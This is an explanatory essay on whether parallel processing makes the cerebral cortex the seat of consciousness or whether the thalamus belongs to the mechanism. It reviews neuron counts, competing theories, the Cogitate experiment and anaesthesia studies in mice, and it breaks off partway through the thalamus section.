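# Cortex, thalamus and consciousness: whether parallel processing sets the cortex apart, and what a brain simulation would have to include

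## The brain structures in dispute and the terms of the question

Consciousness here means experience, or what it is like to see red or feel a pain. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness. In humans it depends on the brain, but neuroscientists disagree about which parts produce it and which only keep those parts working. Most theorists have long given the leading role to the cerebral cortex, the folded sheet that forms the brain's outer surface, as Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* reports. Others point to the thalamus, a paired structure near the middle of the brain that exchanges signals with nearly all of the cortex, or to the brainstem below it. The field is far from agreeing on a theory. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review that found more than 200 distinct approaches to explaining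 consciousness.

According to one argument, experience must come from the cortex, because the cortex does a vast number of things at the same time whereas the thalamus merely passes signals along. If this is right, a mind could in principle do without the thalamus, and a brain simulation that left it out could still have experiences. Judging the argument takes some anatomy and a few distinctions that are easy to blur.

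### The main structures

The neocortex is a sheet of neurons (nerve cells) in six layers, divided between a left and a right hemisphere. It makes up most of the human cortex, and "cortex" below means the neocortex unless stated otherwise. Its areas specialise. The primary visual cortex, at the back of the head, receives signals that began in the eyes, while other areas deal with touch, movement or language.

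The thalamus lies beneath the cortex, with one half in each hemisphere. It is a cluster of nuclei, here meaning compact groups of neurons. *The role of thalamic group II mGlu receptors in health and disease* puts their number at over 30, and finer divisions give about 50. Signals from every sense, except possibly smell, pass through the thalamus on their way to the cortex.

Below the thalamus, the brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. It controls breathing and heartbeat, and it contains the cell groups that keep the rest of the brain awake. Neurologists have known for nearly a century that damage to certain parts of it abolishes consciousness. The cerebellum, a tightly folded structure behind the brainstem, is best known for helping to coordinate movement. The basal ganglia are groups of neurons deep in each hemisphere. The largest are the caudate nucleus and the putamen. The basal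 ganglia help to select actions, and their output inhibits parts of the thalamus. Neuroscientists often use "subcortex" loosely for everything beneath the cortex.

These structures differ enormously in how many neurons they contain, and larger structures do not always have more. The standard figures come from *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009). The team broke brain tissue down into a uniform suspension and counted the cell nuclei that carried a protein typical of neurons. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) gives their results by region. The cortex accounts for 82% of the brain's mass but only 19% of its neurons, and the small cerebellum has about four-fifths of them. For the thalamus and basal ganglia, *Stereological study of the neuronal number and volume of 38 brain subdivisions* (Wegiel, Flory and colleagues, 2014)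 reports counts from sampled slices of tissue. The study was mainly about autism, but its 14 comparison brains serve as a guide to ordinary anatomy.

| Structure | Neurons | Mass | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 86 billion | 1,508 g | Herculano-Houzel |
| Cortex | 16 billion | 1,233 g | Herculano-Houzel |
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 154 g | Herculano-Houzel |
| Everything else | about 1 billion or less | about 120 g | by subtraction |
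| Thalamus, both halves | about 0.1 billion | | Wegiel and colleagues, doubled from one hemisphere |
| Caudate nucleus and putamen, both sides | about 0.23 billion | | Wegiel and colleagues, doubled from one hemisphere |

On these figures the cortex has about 160 neurons for every one in the thalamus. The ratio is rough because it combines two counting methods, and the usual total of 86 billion neurons for the whole brain is itself uncertain because it comes from only four brains, all male. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that so small a sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion, and pointed to a later count of five elderly women's brains that averaged 67 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the original figure. Estimates for the cortex alone vary too. *The uniqueness of the human brain*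 lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Errors of this size would not overturn the proportions, which matter more here than the totals. Most of the brain's neurons are outside the cortex, and very few are in the thalamus.

### Inside the thalamus

The thalamus is called a "relay" because of nuclei like the lateral geniculate nucleus, which has about 1.4 million neurons in each hemisphere and sends signals from the retina to the primary visual cortex. But much of the thalamus has a different source of input. *Thalamic Circuit Diversity* explains a classification, introduced by the neuroscientists Sherman and Guillery, that groups nuclei by the source of their driving input. Driving input carries the message itself, while other input only adjusts how the cell responds. First-order nuclei get their driving input from sensory pathways, and higher-order nuclei get theirs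 from neurons in the fifth layer of the cortex. The main example of a higher-order nucleus is the pulvinar, a large nucleus at the back of the thalamus that can pass signals from one cortical area to another.

According to *The thalamus is more than just a relay*, higher-order nuclei make up most of the thalamus. If so, only a minor part of it fits the description of a switchboard between the senses and the cortex. The classification is not clear-cut, because some nuclei receive driving input from both sources.

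The anatomist Edward Jones proposed a separate classification, which sorts individual cells by where they send their signals. Core cells project narrowly, to the middle layers of a particular cortical area, and preserve the spatial order of what they transmit. Matrix cells project widely, to the upper layers, and cross the boundaries between areas. According to *Neuropsychological evidence of multi-domain network hubs in the human thalamus*, core cells are rich in the protein parvalbumin and matrix cells in another protein, calbindin. A single nucleus usually contains both types, so "matrix" is not the same as "higher-order". More recent data show a gradient between the two types instead of a clean split, so *The perioperative sensory–cognitive interface* treats the distinction as a useful simplification.

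Two other parts of the thalamus often come up in research on consciousness. The intralaminar nuclei lie within a sheet of nerve fibres that runs through the thalamus. *Turning a Negative into a Positive* describes them as the end point of one of the pathways by which the brainstem arouses the cortex. The thalamic reticular nucleus, which Francis Crick called "the guardian of the gateway", is a thin shell of inhibitory cells around the outside of the thalamus. It receives branches from the nerve fibres that run in both directions between thalamus and cortex, but *Analysis of the Neuron Dynamics in Thalamic Reticular Nucleus* notes that it sends its own output only to the thalamus, whose activity it dampens.

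Most thalamic nuclei both send signals to the cortex and receive signals from it, so anatomists call these circuits thalamocortical loops. *Thalamus and consciousness*, a systematic review of 20 years of studies, found no agreement on which nuclei matter most for consciousness. A claim about the thalamus as a whole may therefore be true of only some nuclei.

### State and contents

A person's state of consciousness is whether, and how fully, they are conscious. Being awake, dreaming and being in a coma are different states. The contents of consciousness are what the person is conscious of, such as a red cup or a toothache. State and contents can vary separately. For example, when someone looks from a cup to a window, the contents change but the state stays the same.

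Researchers often measure a person's state of consciousness by wakefulness, which can mislead. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes and go through cycles of sleep and waking but show no sign of awareness. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Mechanisms of General Anesthetics Modulate Different Dimensions of Consciousness* uses them as its example of a dissociation between the level and content of consciousness. Dreamers, conversely, have experiences while asleep. An alert person's brain can also process a picture without the person being aware of seeing it. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) focuses on individual mental states, and on what makes them conscious instead of unconscious and, separately, what gives a conscious state its content.

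Research on the state of consciousness and research on its contents developed largely separately. Bachmann and Hudetz (2014), in *It is time to combine the two main traditions*, join them in a formula, C = L × D, in which consciousness (C) is the product of a level of activity (L) and the specific data the brain is representing (D). Because the two are multiplied, there is no experience if either is zero. Aru, Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness*, also stress that contents depend on state, and look for the cells that link the two.

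The distinction between the state of consciousness and its contents matters because a familiar compromise in the dispute holds that the deep structures account for the state and the cortex for the contents. Evidence that the thalamus controls whether someone is conscious would be consistent with that compromise, but evidence that it shapes what they experience would be harder to reconcile with it.

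### What experience needs and what it consists of

Something is necessary for experience if experience cannot occur without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees experience. To test whether a kind of brain activity is sufficient, an experimenter produces it and checks whether experience follows. To test whether it is necessary, the experimenter removes it and checks whether experience stops. In practice, necessity is hard to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that other structures may take over after an injury, and that several regions may do the same job, so that no single one is indispensable. A structure could also be necessary in humans without being necessary for consciousness in general, since birds, whose brains have a different layout, may well be conscious.

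Showing that a brain structure is necessary for consciousness also leaves open whether it is an enabling condition or a constitutive part. An enabling condition is needed for something to occur but is not part of what produces it. A television's power supply is an enabling condition for the picture, and the brain's blood supply is one for experience. A constitutive part belongs to the mechanism whose activity makes up the thing in question, as the screen's panel does for the picture. Cutting the power and smashing the panel both make the picture vanish, and someone who only watches the screen go dark cannot tell which happened. Similarly, when an injury abolishes consciousness, the loss alone does not show whether the damaged tissue was an enabling condition for experience or part of what experience consists of.

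Another approach is to look instead for parts whose changes match changes in the picture. This test helps but does not settle the matter. It rules out the power supply, since tampering with that can dim or cut off the picture but never turn a football match into a film. But the aerial passes, because changing its signal changes the picture, even though it is not part of the screen. The eyes are a little like the aerial. They determine much of what a waking person sees, yet people see things in dreams with their eyes shut. The thalamus could resemble the power supply, the aerial or the screen, and its nuclei need not all resemble the same one.

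The usual technical definition of the neural correlate of consciousness carries the same ambiguity. The philosopher David Chalmers defines it as a minimal neural system whose states map onto states of consciousness, where a given state of the system is sufficient "under conditions C" for the matching experience. Those conditions are the background that has to be in place. Much of the argument over the thalamus is about whether it belongs in the minimal system or in the background. Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru (2020), in *Dendritic integration theory*, revive the older idea that thalamus and cortex together are the "crucial constituent" of the mechanism. Those who favour the cortex see the structures beneath it as closer to a power supply, the comparison that Scientific American uses.

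### Four ways of describing how a system processes

Suppose an office has a thousand clerks and a pile of sums to do. Processing is serial if one clerk works through the pile a step at a time, and parallel if all thousand work at once, whether or not they communicate. It is recurrent if one clerk's result goes to a colleague whose answer comes back, directly or through others, and changes the first clerk's work. Integration is the degree to which the clerks affect one another, so that the office acts as a whole.

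A system can fit one of these descriptions without fitting another. For example, a thousand clerks working in sealed rooms are massively parallel, but their work is not integrated. Two clerks who keep correcting each other's work are recurrent, with hardly any parallelism. Real brains combine all four properties. When an image reaches the visual cortex, many neurons in each area respond at the same time (parallel), activity sweeps from lower areas to higher ones (roughly serial), and feedback then runs back down (recurrent). *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness and Attention* notes that some of this feedback stays within the cortex and some goes through the thalamus. A theorist can therefore emphasize recurrence without favoring the cortex over the thalamus. Similarly, people who praise the cortex for its "parallel processing" may mean its integration, which needs different evidence.

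### The claim under test

The argument for the cortex that opened this discussion contains three claims:

1. The cortex is massively parallel and the thalamus is not.
2. This parallelism is what matters for consciousness.
3. The thalamus is therefore dispensable in principle.

Anatomy can mostly settle whether the cortex is unusually parallel, but not whether parallelism has anything to do with experience. That requires a theory of consciousness, or at least evidence that parallelism and experience occur together. Even if the premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion, because experience might require something in addition to parallel processing, and the thalamus might provide it.

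Calling the thalamus "dispensable" is a substantive claim only if the cortex would go on producing experience with a much simpler substitute, such as steady background stimulation that did none of the thalamus's own processing. In principle, an engineer might replace any part of a brain, including the cortex, with a device that does the same job, so replacing the thalamus in that way would show nothing special about it.

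No prominent theorist seems to have defended all three claims together, but parts of the argument appear separately. In a discussion under *the thalamus heart of the brain and seat of consciousness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter places most of the sophisticated processing in the cortex and compares the thalamus to a valve, which can stop the flow of water but is not its source. The same commenter holds that consciousness happens throughout the thalamocortical loops, which does not support leaving the thalamus out. The psychologist Bernard Baars does connect consciousness with parallel wiring, but in *Interactive Wiring of Cortex and Thalamus* (2012) he calls the wiring "parallel-INTERACTIVE" and attributes it to both structures. Scientific American's *This Brain Discovery May Overturn a Century-Old Theory* mentions researchers who think that simulating the brain's roughly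 two million cortical columns, small vertical groups of neurons, might come very close to genuine artificial intelligence. Extending that prediction from intelligence to conscious experience would require a further argument.

The claim therefore has to be judged on its merits, which means answering three questions. What, if anything, is special about the cortex? Which structures are necessary for experience, and does each help produce it or only support the structures that do? And what would a brain simulation have to include for there to be good reason to think it conscious?

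## The view that the cortex produces consciousness and other structures support it

Neuroscientists who think the cortex produces consciousness accept that a person whose brainstem or thalamus stopped working would not be conscious. They hold that activity in the cortex makes up the experience, while the deeper structures keep the cortex in a waking state and send it signals. They agree much less about which part of the cortex matters and what it has to do.

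### The evidence for the cortex

When a person's left and right eyes are shown different pictures, the person usually sees first one and then the other, although neither picture changes. During this binocular rivalry, a neuron whose firing switches with the perceived picture follows the experience rather than the stimulus. The psychologist Stanislas Dehaene (2026) reports in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente* that decades of recordings in monkeys found such switching in roughly 20% of neurons in the earliest visual areas of the cortex, 40% in intermediate areas and 90% in areas of the temporal lobe that respond to whole objects. The contents of consciousness therefore track activity in the cortex, and more closely the further a signal has travelled from the eyes. The match is imperfect even in the temporal lobe, where Dehaene notes that a 2020 experiment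 by Hesse and Tsao found face-selective neurons that also carried information about the face not perceived at the time.

Damage to a small area of cortex can remove one kind of conscious content and spare the rest. Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017), in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back…*, collected the clinical evidence. People with injuries to the right fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain, lose the ability to recognise faces. Injuries to part of the occipital lobe, at the back of the head, take away the experience of colour, and some of the worst affected patients do not notice the loss. Surgeons can make a patient see flashes by applying a weak current to the early visual areas, or disrupt face perception by applying it to the right fusiform area.

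Taken alone, such effects could mean that this tissue only delivers signals to whatever produces the experience. Boly and colleagues answer that faces and colours also appear in dreams and imagination, so the pathway from the eyes triggers those contents but does not constitute them. This is a good argument for excluding the eyes and the optic nerves, but a weaker one for excluding the higher-order nuclei of the thalamus, which get their driving input from the cortex and could therefore take part in a dream.

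Blindsight is the best-known reason to doubt that the structures beneath the cortex can produce visual experience by themselves. People with damage to the primary visual cortex may insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when asked to guess where a light is in that area, they point to it far more often than chance would predict. Scientific American mentions similar cases in hearing and smell. The eyes still send signals to structures beneath the cortex, and those signals apparently guide action without any experience the person can report. But these patients keep most of their cortex, and some signals may reach it by other routes, so the cortex may also help guide the action. The injury also breaks the loop between the primary visual cortex and the lateral geniculate nucleus, so if visual experience depends on that loop, the same loss would follow.

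Matthias Michel, a philosopher at MIT, concludes from research on vision that even seeing a dim light would "require something like the cortex", as he told Scientific American. The first forward sweep of activity through the visual areas seems to happen without awareness, and people report seeing a picture only once feedback starts circulating within the cortex. Much of human behaviour is unconscious, so an animal's reactions to its surroundings are weak evidence that it experiences them. Michel thinks a brain organised like a human one is better evidence, so he attributes consciousness to other mammals and to birds, but not to fish or insects. He includes birds, which have no layered cortex, because their pallium, the outer part of the forebrain, does an equivalent job.

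The case of birds shows that Michel's view requires a kind of processing rather than a kind of tissue. It also exposes a gap in the view, because although a brain organised like a human one is a reason to expect experience, a brain organised differently is only a weak reason to expect none, unless no other organisation can produce experience. Michel does name a result that would shake his view. He "would be blown away" if stimulating the structures beneath the cortex restored the sensation of pain in someone who had lost it through cortical damage.

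### Three accounts of the mechanism

Much of the cortex can process a picture that the person never consciously sees, so a theory of consciousness has to explain why only some processing is conscious. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it is broadcast to networks across the brain. Baars proposed the idea in the 1980s, and Dehaene, the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux and others developed an account of how neurons could implement it. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) start from the premise that many specialised networks in the brain work in parallel and unconsciously at any given time. One might process faces and another positions in space. Another population of neurons, the workspace, has long fibres that link these networks. Workspace neurons occur in many areas but are densest in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the frontal lobes.

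Dehaene and Changeux simulated the process in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (2005), using a chain of four model areas. Every stimulus sent a brief pulse into the lower two. If the stimulus lasted long enough, activity also reached the upper two, whose feedback amplified the signal that had activated them, and the chain settled into a long-lasting, reverberating state. Dehaene and Changeux call this sudden change ignition. The neurons that represent the stimulus keep one another active and suppress those that represent competing stimuli. The workspace then makes the information available to the networks for memory, speech and planning, and the theory holds that being conscious of something consists in this availability.

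*Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by van Vugt and colleagues that fits the model closely. Monkeys signalled with an eye movement whether they had seen a faint stimulus. Stimuli they missed still excited the visual cortex, sometimes strongly, but only those they saw set off strong and lasting activity in the frontal cortex. The same frontal activity appeared when a monkey reported a stimulus that was not there. However, because the monkeys had to respond, some of this activity may reflect the decision to report rather than the seeing.

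In workspace theory, the thalamus is more than a relay. Baars initially thought the main structure of the workspace was a network running through the brainstem and thalamus. Mashour and colleagues object that this conflates the level of consciousness with its content, and they place the workspace neurons in the cortex. But they also cite evidence that the loops that sustain neural activity pass through the thalamus, and they conclude that conscious access is "not a purely cortical phenomenon". Dehaene calls ignition "a thalamo-cortical state". In this theory, experience is also not attributed to parallel processing. According to Marti, Sigman and Dehaene, the brain processes several stimuli in parallel at the sensory level, but the stimuli gain conscious access strictly one at a time.

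According to recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed, feedback among sensory areas is enough for experience. The wider spread of activity to frontal areas only gives the person access to the experience, for example to report it. Mashour and colleagues describe an example of the evidence behind this idea, a study by Supèr and colleagues in which monkeys looked for a square made of short lines that tilted one way, on a background of lines that tilted the other way. At first, neurons in the primary visual cortex responded identically to the square and the background. A little later they responded more strongly to the square, but only when the monkey detected it. The lines had not changed, so the extra activity probably came from higher visual areas. Such loops run between areas of the cortex, and the role of the thalamus is to deliver the signal that starts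 them, although the idea of feedback is also compatible with loops through the thalamus.

The workspace and recurrent theories disagree about stimuli that a person does not attend to. Noorman and colleagues (2024) made images hard to report, either by impairing perception directly or by drawing attention away. Participants performed equally poorly in both conditions, but the brain's processing of complex features stayed relatively intact only when they were distracted, probably because local feedback survived. Lamme could count an image seen under distraction as experienced but not accessed, whereas a workspace theorist would call its processing unconscious. Mashour and colleagues point out that nobody can yet test Lamme's claim, because doing so would require a way to produce experience without access.

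Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it affects itself as a whole, regardless of what task it performs. The present state of a set of neurons constrains that set's own past and future. Roughly, the set's integrated information, or phi, is how much of this constraint would be lost if the set were cut at its weakest point. If some cut would remove none of this constraint, phi is zero. Among overlapping sets, only the one with the highest phi is conscious.

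Nobody can calculate phi for a whole human brain, so the theory's supporters argue from anatomy. Neurons towards the back of the cortex have dense, grid-like connections with their neighbours, which should make phi high. Supporters therefore expect phi to be highest in a posterior "hot zone" that includes parts of the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes. Boly and colleagues, who include Tononi, class the diffuse projections from the thalamus as a background condition, along with the cortex's blood supply, which would make the projections an enabling condition. The definition of phi does not require this, though. If some thalamic cells belonged to the set with the highest phi, they would be a constitutive part of the mechanism.

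### The dispute between the front and the back of the cortex

Boly and colleagues base their case against the prefrontal cortex partly on people who lost most of it and stayed conscious. One man, Patient A, toured a neurological institute after surgeons had removed large parts of both his frontal lobes. His group included two distinguished neurologists, and for more than an hour nobody noticed anything unusual. Another patient's IQ rose after a similar operation. The evidence about the back of the brain is less direct, since large injuries to both sides of it are very rare. Among patients who remained in a vegetative state a year after a head injury, 98% had damage to the rear part of the fibre bundle that joins the hemispheres. Injuries that severe often harm other structures too, so the figure does not show that losing posterior cortex abolished consciousness.

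Dehaene replies with a study of 15 patients who had damage to the left prefrontal cortex. The experimenters flashed a digit and quickly covered it with another image. The patients needed easier conditions than healthy people to see the digit, and even when they named digits equally well, they reported seeing them less often. Dehaene concludes that the prefrontal cortex plays a causal role in conscious perception. Boly and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same study. Because the patients still saw digits, they argue that the frontal areas only adjust the mechanism from outside. The distinction between enabling conditions and constitutive parts is therefore as hard to apply within the cortex as it is to the thalamus.

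Recordings have not settled the argument either. In one brain-scanning study, frontal activity during binocular rivalry fell sharply when people watched without having to report what they saw. But single-neuron recordings in monkeys revealed prefrontal cells that tracked the image the animal perceived, even when the experimenters inferred its perception from involuntary eye movements alone. In *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from inside the human brain, Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) report that researchers still disagree on whether the neural correlates of consciousness include prefrontal regions.

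### Hawkins and the voting columns

The published view closest to the claim that parallel cortical processing explains experience is the Thousand Brains theory of Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who founded the company Palm before turning to neuroscience. According to Closer to Truth's *Hawkins’s Thousand-Brain Remembered Modeling*, Hawkins divides the human neocortex into roughly 150,000 columns. The earlier estimate of two million is much higher because researchers use "column" for units of different sizes. He proposes that each column learns complete models of objects instead of detecting one feature and passing it up a hierarchy. The column stores what it senses at each location in a reference frame, a kind of map attached to the object, so learning requires movement as well as sensation.

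When someone touches a mug in the dark with several fingers, the column that receives signals from one fingertip might detect a curved edge, which could belong to a mug, a bowl or a jar. Another column might detect a handle. Neither column can identify the object alone, but they share the possibilities through long-range connections and settle on the one object that fits all the signals. Hawkins calls this voting and uses it to explain why people perceive a single stable world although thousands of models are running at once.

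Hawkins's theory is mainly about intelligence. Voting could explain why we perceive a unified world, but not why perceiving it feels like anything. Hawkins bases his account of awareness on memory. He holds that a system is conscious if it models the world, continuously stores the states of its model and recalls them. He thinks that someone who did something, had the memory erased and then watched a video of it would conclude that they had not been conscious at the time. One could reply that they were conscious and forgot. Hawkins attributes the difference between how red looks and how a trumpet sounds to what each patch of cortex is connected to. Critics object that this restates the correlation without explaining the feeling.

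Hawkins comes close to saying that the deeper structures are dispensable. He holds that a machine built on Thousand Brains principles would be conscious, though without emotion, because it would lack the drives of the older parts of the brain. But parallelism alone does not support this claim. The 150,000 parallel models would be isolated from one another if the columns did not influence one another in order to vote, which is integration. The system must also remember its own states.

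### The Cogitate experiment

Supporters of rival theories had mostly tested their own predictions in their own laboratories. The Cogitate consortium brought supporters of workspace theory and integrated information theory together with researchers committed to neither. They agreed in advance on an experiment, what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the results of the first experiment.

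The 256 participants viewed faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown from the front, left or right for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for particular targets, such as one face and one object, so the letters in that block were irrelevant to the task but still plainly visible. Comparing relevant with irrelevant pictures helped to separate the effects of seeing a picture from those of doing the task. The team scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which locates activity well but is slow to register changes, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields and can follow rapid changes. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. For the two scanning methods, the team used a third of the data to tune its analysis and ran the final tests on the rest.

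| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can a computer decode what the person sees? | Predicted: prefrontal cortex. Result: category yes; orientation and identity largely no | Predicted: best in posterior cortex, with nothing gained by adding prefrontal data. Result: held |
| How does the brain maintain the content? | Predicted: brief prefrontal ignition when the picture appears and again when it disappears. Result: only the first occurred | Predicted: sustained posterior activity. Result: held for category, not for orientation |
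| Which areas synchronise? | Predicted: brief synchrony between prefrontal and object-processing areas. Result: failed on the agreed measure, held in part on another | Predicted: sustained synchrony within posterior cortex. Result: failed |

Using the intracranial recordings, a program could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy from the posterior cortex and about 70% from the prefrontal cortex. Guessing would give 50%. For the direction of a face, accuracy was about 95% from the posterior cortex but no better than chance from the prefrontal cortex. If the workspace broadcasts everything a person is conscious of, it should have broadcast the direction too.

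According to Ferrante and colleagues, the most serious failure for workspace theory was the missing second ignition. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses in the main analysis, although many responded when the picture appeared. The most serious failure for integrated information theory was the lack of sustained synchrony, because that theory ties experience to how the parts of a network affect one another. Its prediction about duration succeeded, but only 25 of 657 posterior electrodes stayed active for as long as the picture was up. The synchrony result is less secure than the ignition result because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

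Dehaene rejects the verdict on the second ignition. He thinks viewers registered each picture and then let their minds wander, so they often didn't notice when it disappeared. In the protocol both sides had agreed to, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), the prediction applied "if this offset is consciously detected", but the experiment did not measure whether viewers detected it. Ferrante and colleagues answer that a change from a picture to a blank screen is a clear change in experience, which the workspace should have registered somehow.

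A later study, *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period* (2026), gives Dehaene some support. People respond to a sound more slowly when they are occupied with something else. The appearance of a picture slowed their responses even when the picture was irrelevant, while its disappearance had a much weaker and less consistent effect. The delay measures how long a picture occupies a mental bottleneck, so someone who, like Lamme, separates experience from access can accept the result and still maintain that the picture was experienced the whole time it was shown. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, two members of the consortium, question the assumption that waking experience is a continuous stream.

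Dehaene's other, stronger objection is that the data contain no comparison between seen and unseen pictures, because every picture in the experiment was visible. Visual neurons respond selectively even under general anaesthesia, so the sustained posterior activity might have been unconscious. Cogitate's second experiment supplies the comparison by showing faces and objects to people absorbed in a video game, who sometimes miss them. Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues presented results from this design in May 2026, in *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*. According to Dehaene, responses to seen and unseen pictures begin to differ about 200 milliseconds after the picture appears, and a further signal begins at about 350 milliseconds, before any request to report.

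### Why these failures do not favour the deeper brain

The experiment tested no predictions from theories about the thalamus or the brainstem, so the failure of two cortical theories does not count in favour of either structure. The consortium compared only regions in the cortex, and Stockart and colleagues note that MEG is relatively insensitive to anything deeper. The failed predictions were also narrower than the claim that the cortex produces experience. Ferrante and colleagues separate the core of each theory, such as broadcasting or phi, from its proposed location in the brain. They tested the location, which a theorist could change while keeping the core.

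Other cortical theories also remain viable. Recurrent processing theory shares the prediction about posterior content, which held, and does not require sustained synchrony with the earliest visual areas. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the more important lesson of Cogitate concerns the measurements, because several theories predict the same cortical signals, so finding or missing a signal rarely singles out one of them.

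The evidence for the cortex has a similar limit. Decoding a face from activity in the posterior cortex shows that the cortex carries information about the face, but not that the cortex alone produces the experience. Cogitate did not test whether the thalamus carried the same information at the same time.

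## The view that the thalamus is part of the mechanism, or its site

Theorists who give the thalamus a larger role make one of two claims. Most hold that experience depends on a circuit running from thalamus to cortex and back, so that neither structure produces it alone. A few, chiefly the psychologist Lawrence Ward, hold that experience takes place in the thalamus and that the cortex only prepares its contents. Evidence for the circuit does not necessarily support Ward's claim, because the circuit also includes the cortex.

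### The loop as the mechanism

In *A theory of consciousness*, an interview recorded in 2005, the biologist Gerald Edelman says the crucial change came roughly 225 to 250 million years ago, when the circuits joining thalamus and cortex expanded. This let areas towards the back of the brain, which sort current sensations, exchange signals with areas further forward, which hold memories of what had been good or bad for the animal. Edelman called this exchange re-entry, and thought it was valuable because it let an animal make an enormous number of discriminations. The sensory nuclei of the thalamus exchange signals with the cortex but not with one another, and the reticular nucleus helps to select which of them are most active by inhibiting them.

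The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás gave timing a larger role. In his account, the thalamus and cortex resonate at about 40 cycles a second, and this shared rhythm binds separate features, such as a colour and a shape, into one perception. But synchrony alone is not enough for consciousness. *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness and Attention* notes that when the inhibition between reticular cells and other thalamic cells fails, the thalamus produces more of the slow, synchronous waves typical of absence seizures, in which people lose consciousness.

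Edelman and Llinás described whole regions exchanging signals. More recent versions of the idea specify which cells do it, and so make predictions that experimenters can test on single neurons.

### Dendritic integration theory

Dendritic integration theory, which Jaan Aru, Talis Bachmann, Matthew Larkum and Mototaka Suzuki developed, starts from one type of cortical cell, the layer 5 pyramidal neuron. Its cell body lies deep in the cortex, but its dendrites, the branches that collect input, reach all the way to the surface. Sattin, Magnani and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, describe an earlier theory by LaBerge and Kasevich that also tied consciousness to these long dendrites. The newer theory adds an account of what the thalamus does to them:

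1. Signals that began in the senses arrive near the cell body, from first-order thalamic nuclei and lower cortical areas.
2. Signals from higher cortical areas arrive at the top of the cell. They carry context, such as what the animal expects to feel.
3. If the top of the cell and the region around the cell body are active at nearly the same time, the neuron fires a rapid burst instead of isolated spikes.
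4. The top can influence the cell body only if the stretch of dendrite between them is receptive, and input from matrix cells in the thalamus helps to keep it so.
5. Many of these neurons send their output to higher-order thalamic nuclei. Matrix cells there project back across wide areas of cortex, including to the neurons that drove them, which closes the loop.

According to the theory, a person is conscious of something when the neurons that represent it take part in this loop. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that cortical processing is unconscious if it does not reach the matrix cells, however elaborate it is. They also deny that any particular area of cortex is crucial. If they are right, the dispute over whether consciousness depends on the front or the back of the cortex is partly misconceived. Prefrontal and parietal areas would stand out in experiments because they have especially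 strong connections with the relevant thalamic nuclei.

The loop takes time to complete, and Bachmann and colleagues use this delay to explain masking. A picture flashed 50 to 70 milliseconds before another in the same place may go unseen. They suggest that the first picture starts the loop, but the second has arrived by the time the thalamic signal returns to the cortex, so the second picture benefits from the signal instead. They do not claim that only their theory can explain such effects, and workspace theorists have their own account.

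More direct evidence comes from rodents. Murayama and Larkum blew puffs of air at an animal's hind limb and measured the response at the tops of layer 5 cells. The response was four times as strong in quiet wakefulness as under anaesthesia, and 14 times as strong when the animal moved the limb in response. Bachmann and colleagues assume that an animal that moved had felt the puff. They attribute the fourfold rise to the change of state, and the larger rise to state and content together. As Aru and colleagues acknowledge, Murayama and Larkum did not interpret the result that way, and the movement might have added to the activity.

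In another experiment, Takahashi and colleagues trained mice to lick when something deflected a whisker. Activity at the tops of the cells predicted which faint touches a mouse would detect. When the team stimulated the tops, mice detected weaker touches and sometimes licked when nothing had touched them. Bachmann and colleagues think those mice felt an illusory touch. That is plausible, but a lick shows only that the mouse responded as it does to a touch. In a follow-up, detection was linked more closely to layer 5 cells that project beneath the cortex than to those with denser connections to other cortical areas, as a theory of thalamocortical loops would predict.

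### The anaesthesia experiment

Under general anaesthesia people lose consciousness, yet signals from the senses still reach the cortex and most cortical neurons can still fire. Suzuki and Larkum looked for an explanation inside the layer 5 cells of mice, in an experiment published in 2020. They made the tops of the cells sensitive to light, shone light on them, and recorded the response at the cell body. The cells fired rapidly in awake mice but not in anaesthetised ones. The top of the cell had become disconnected from its output. ECN Berlin's *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* reports that three different anaesthetics had this effect.

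Suzuki and Larkum then reproduced the disconnection in awake mice, either by blocking the dendrite's metabotropic glutamate receptors, through which thalamic input adjusts the cell, or by using a drug to silence the posteromedial nucleus, a higher-order thalamic nucleus that deals with touch. Blocking receptors for acetylcholine, one of the chemicals that keep the brain awake, also weakened the connection, so the thalamus is not the only thing that controls it. Blocking receptors for noradrenaline did not weaken it, which is puzzling because other studies link noradrenaline to conscious perception.

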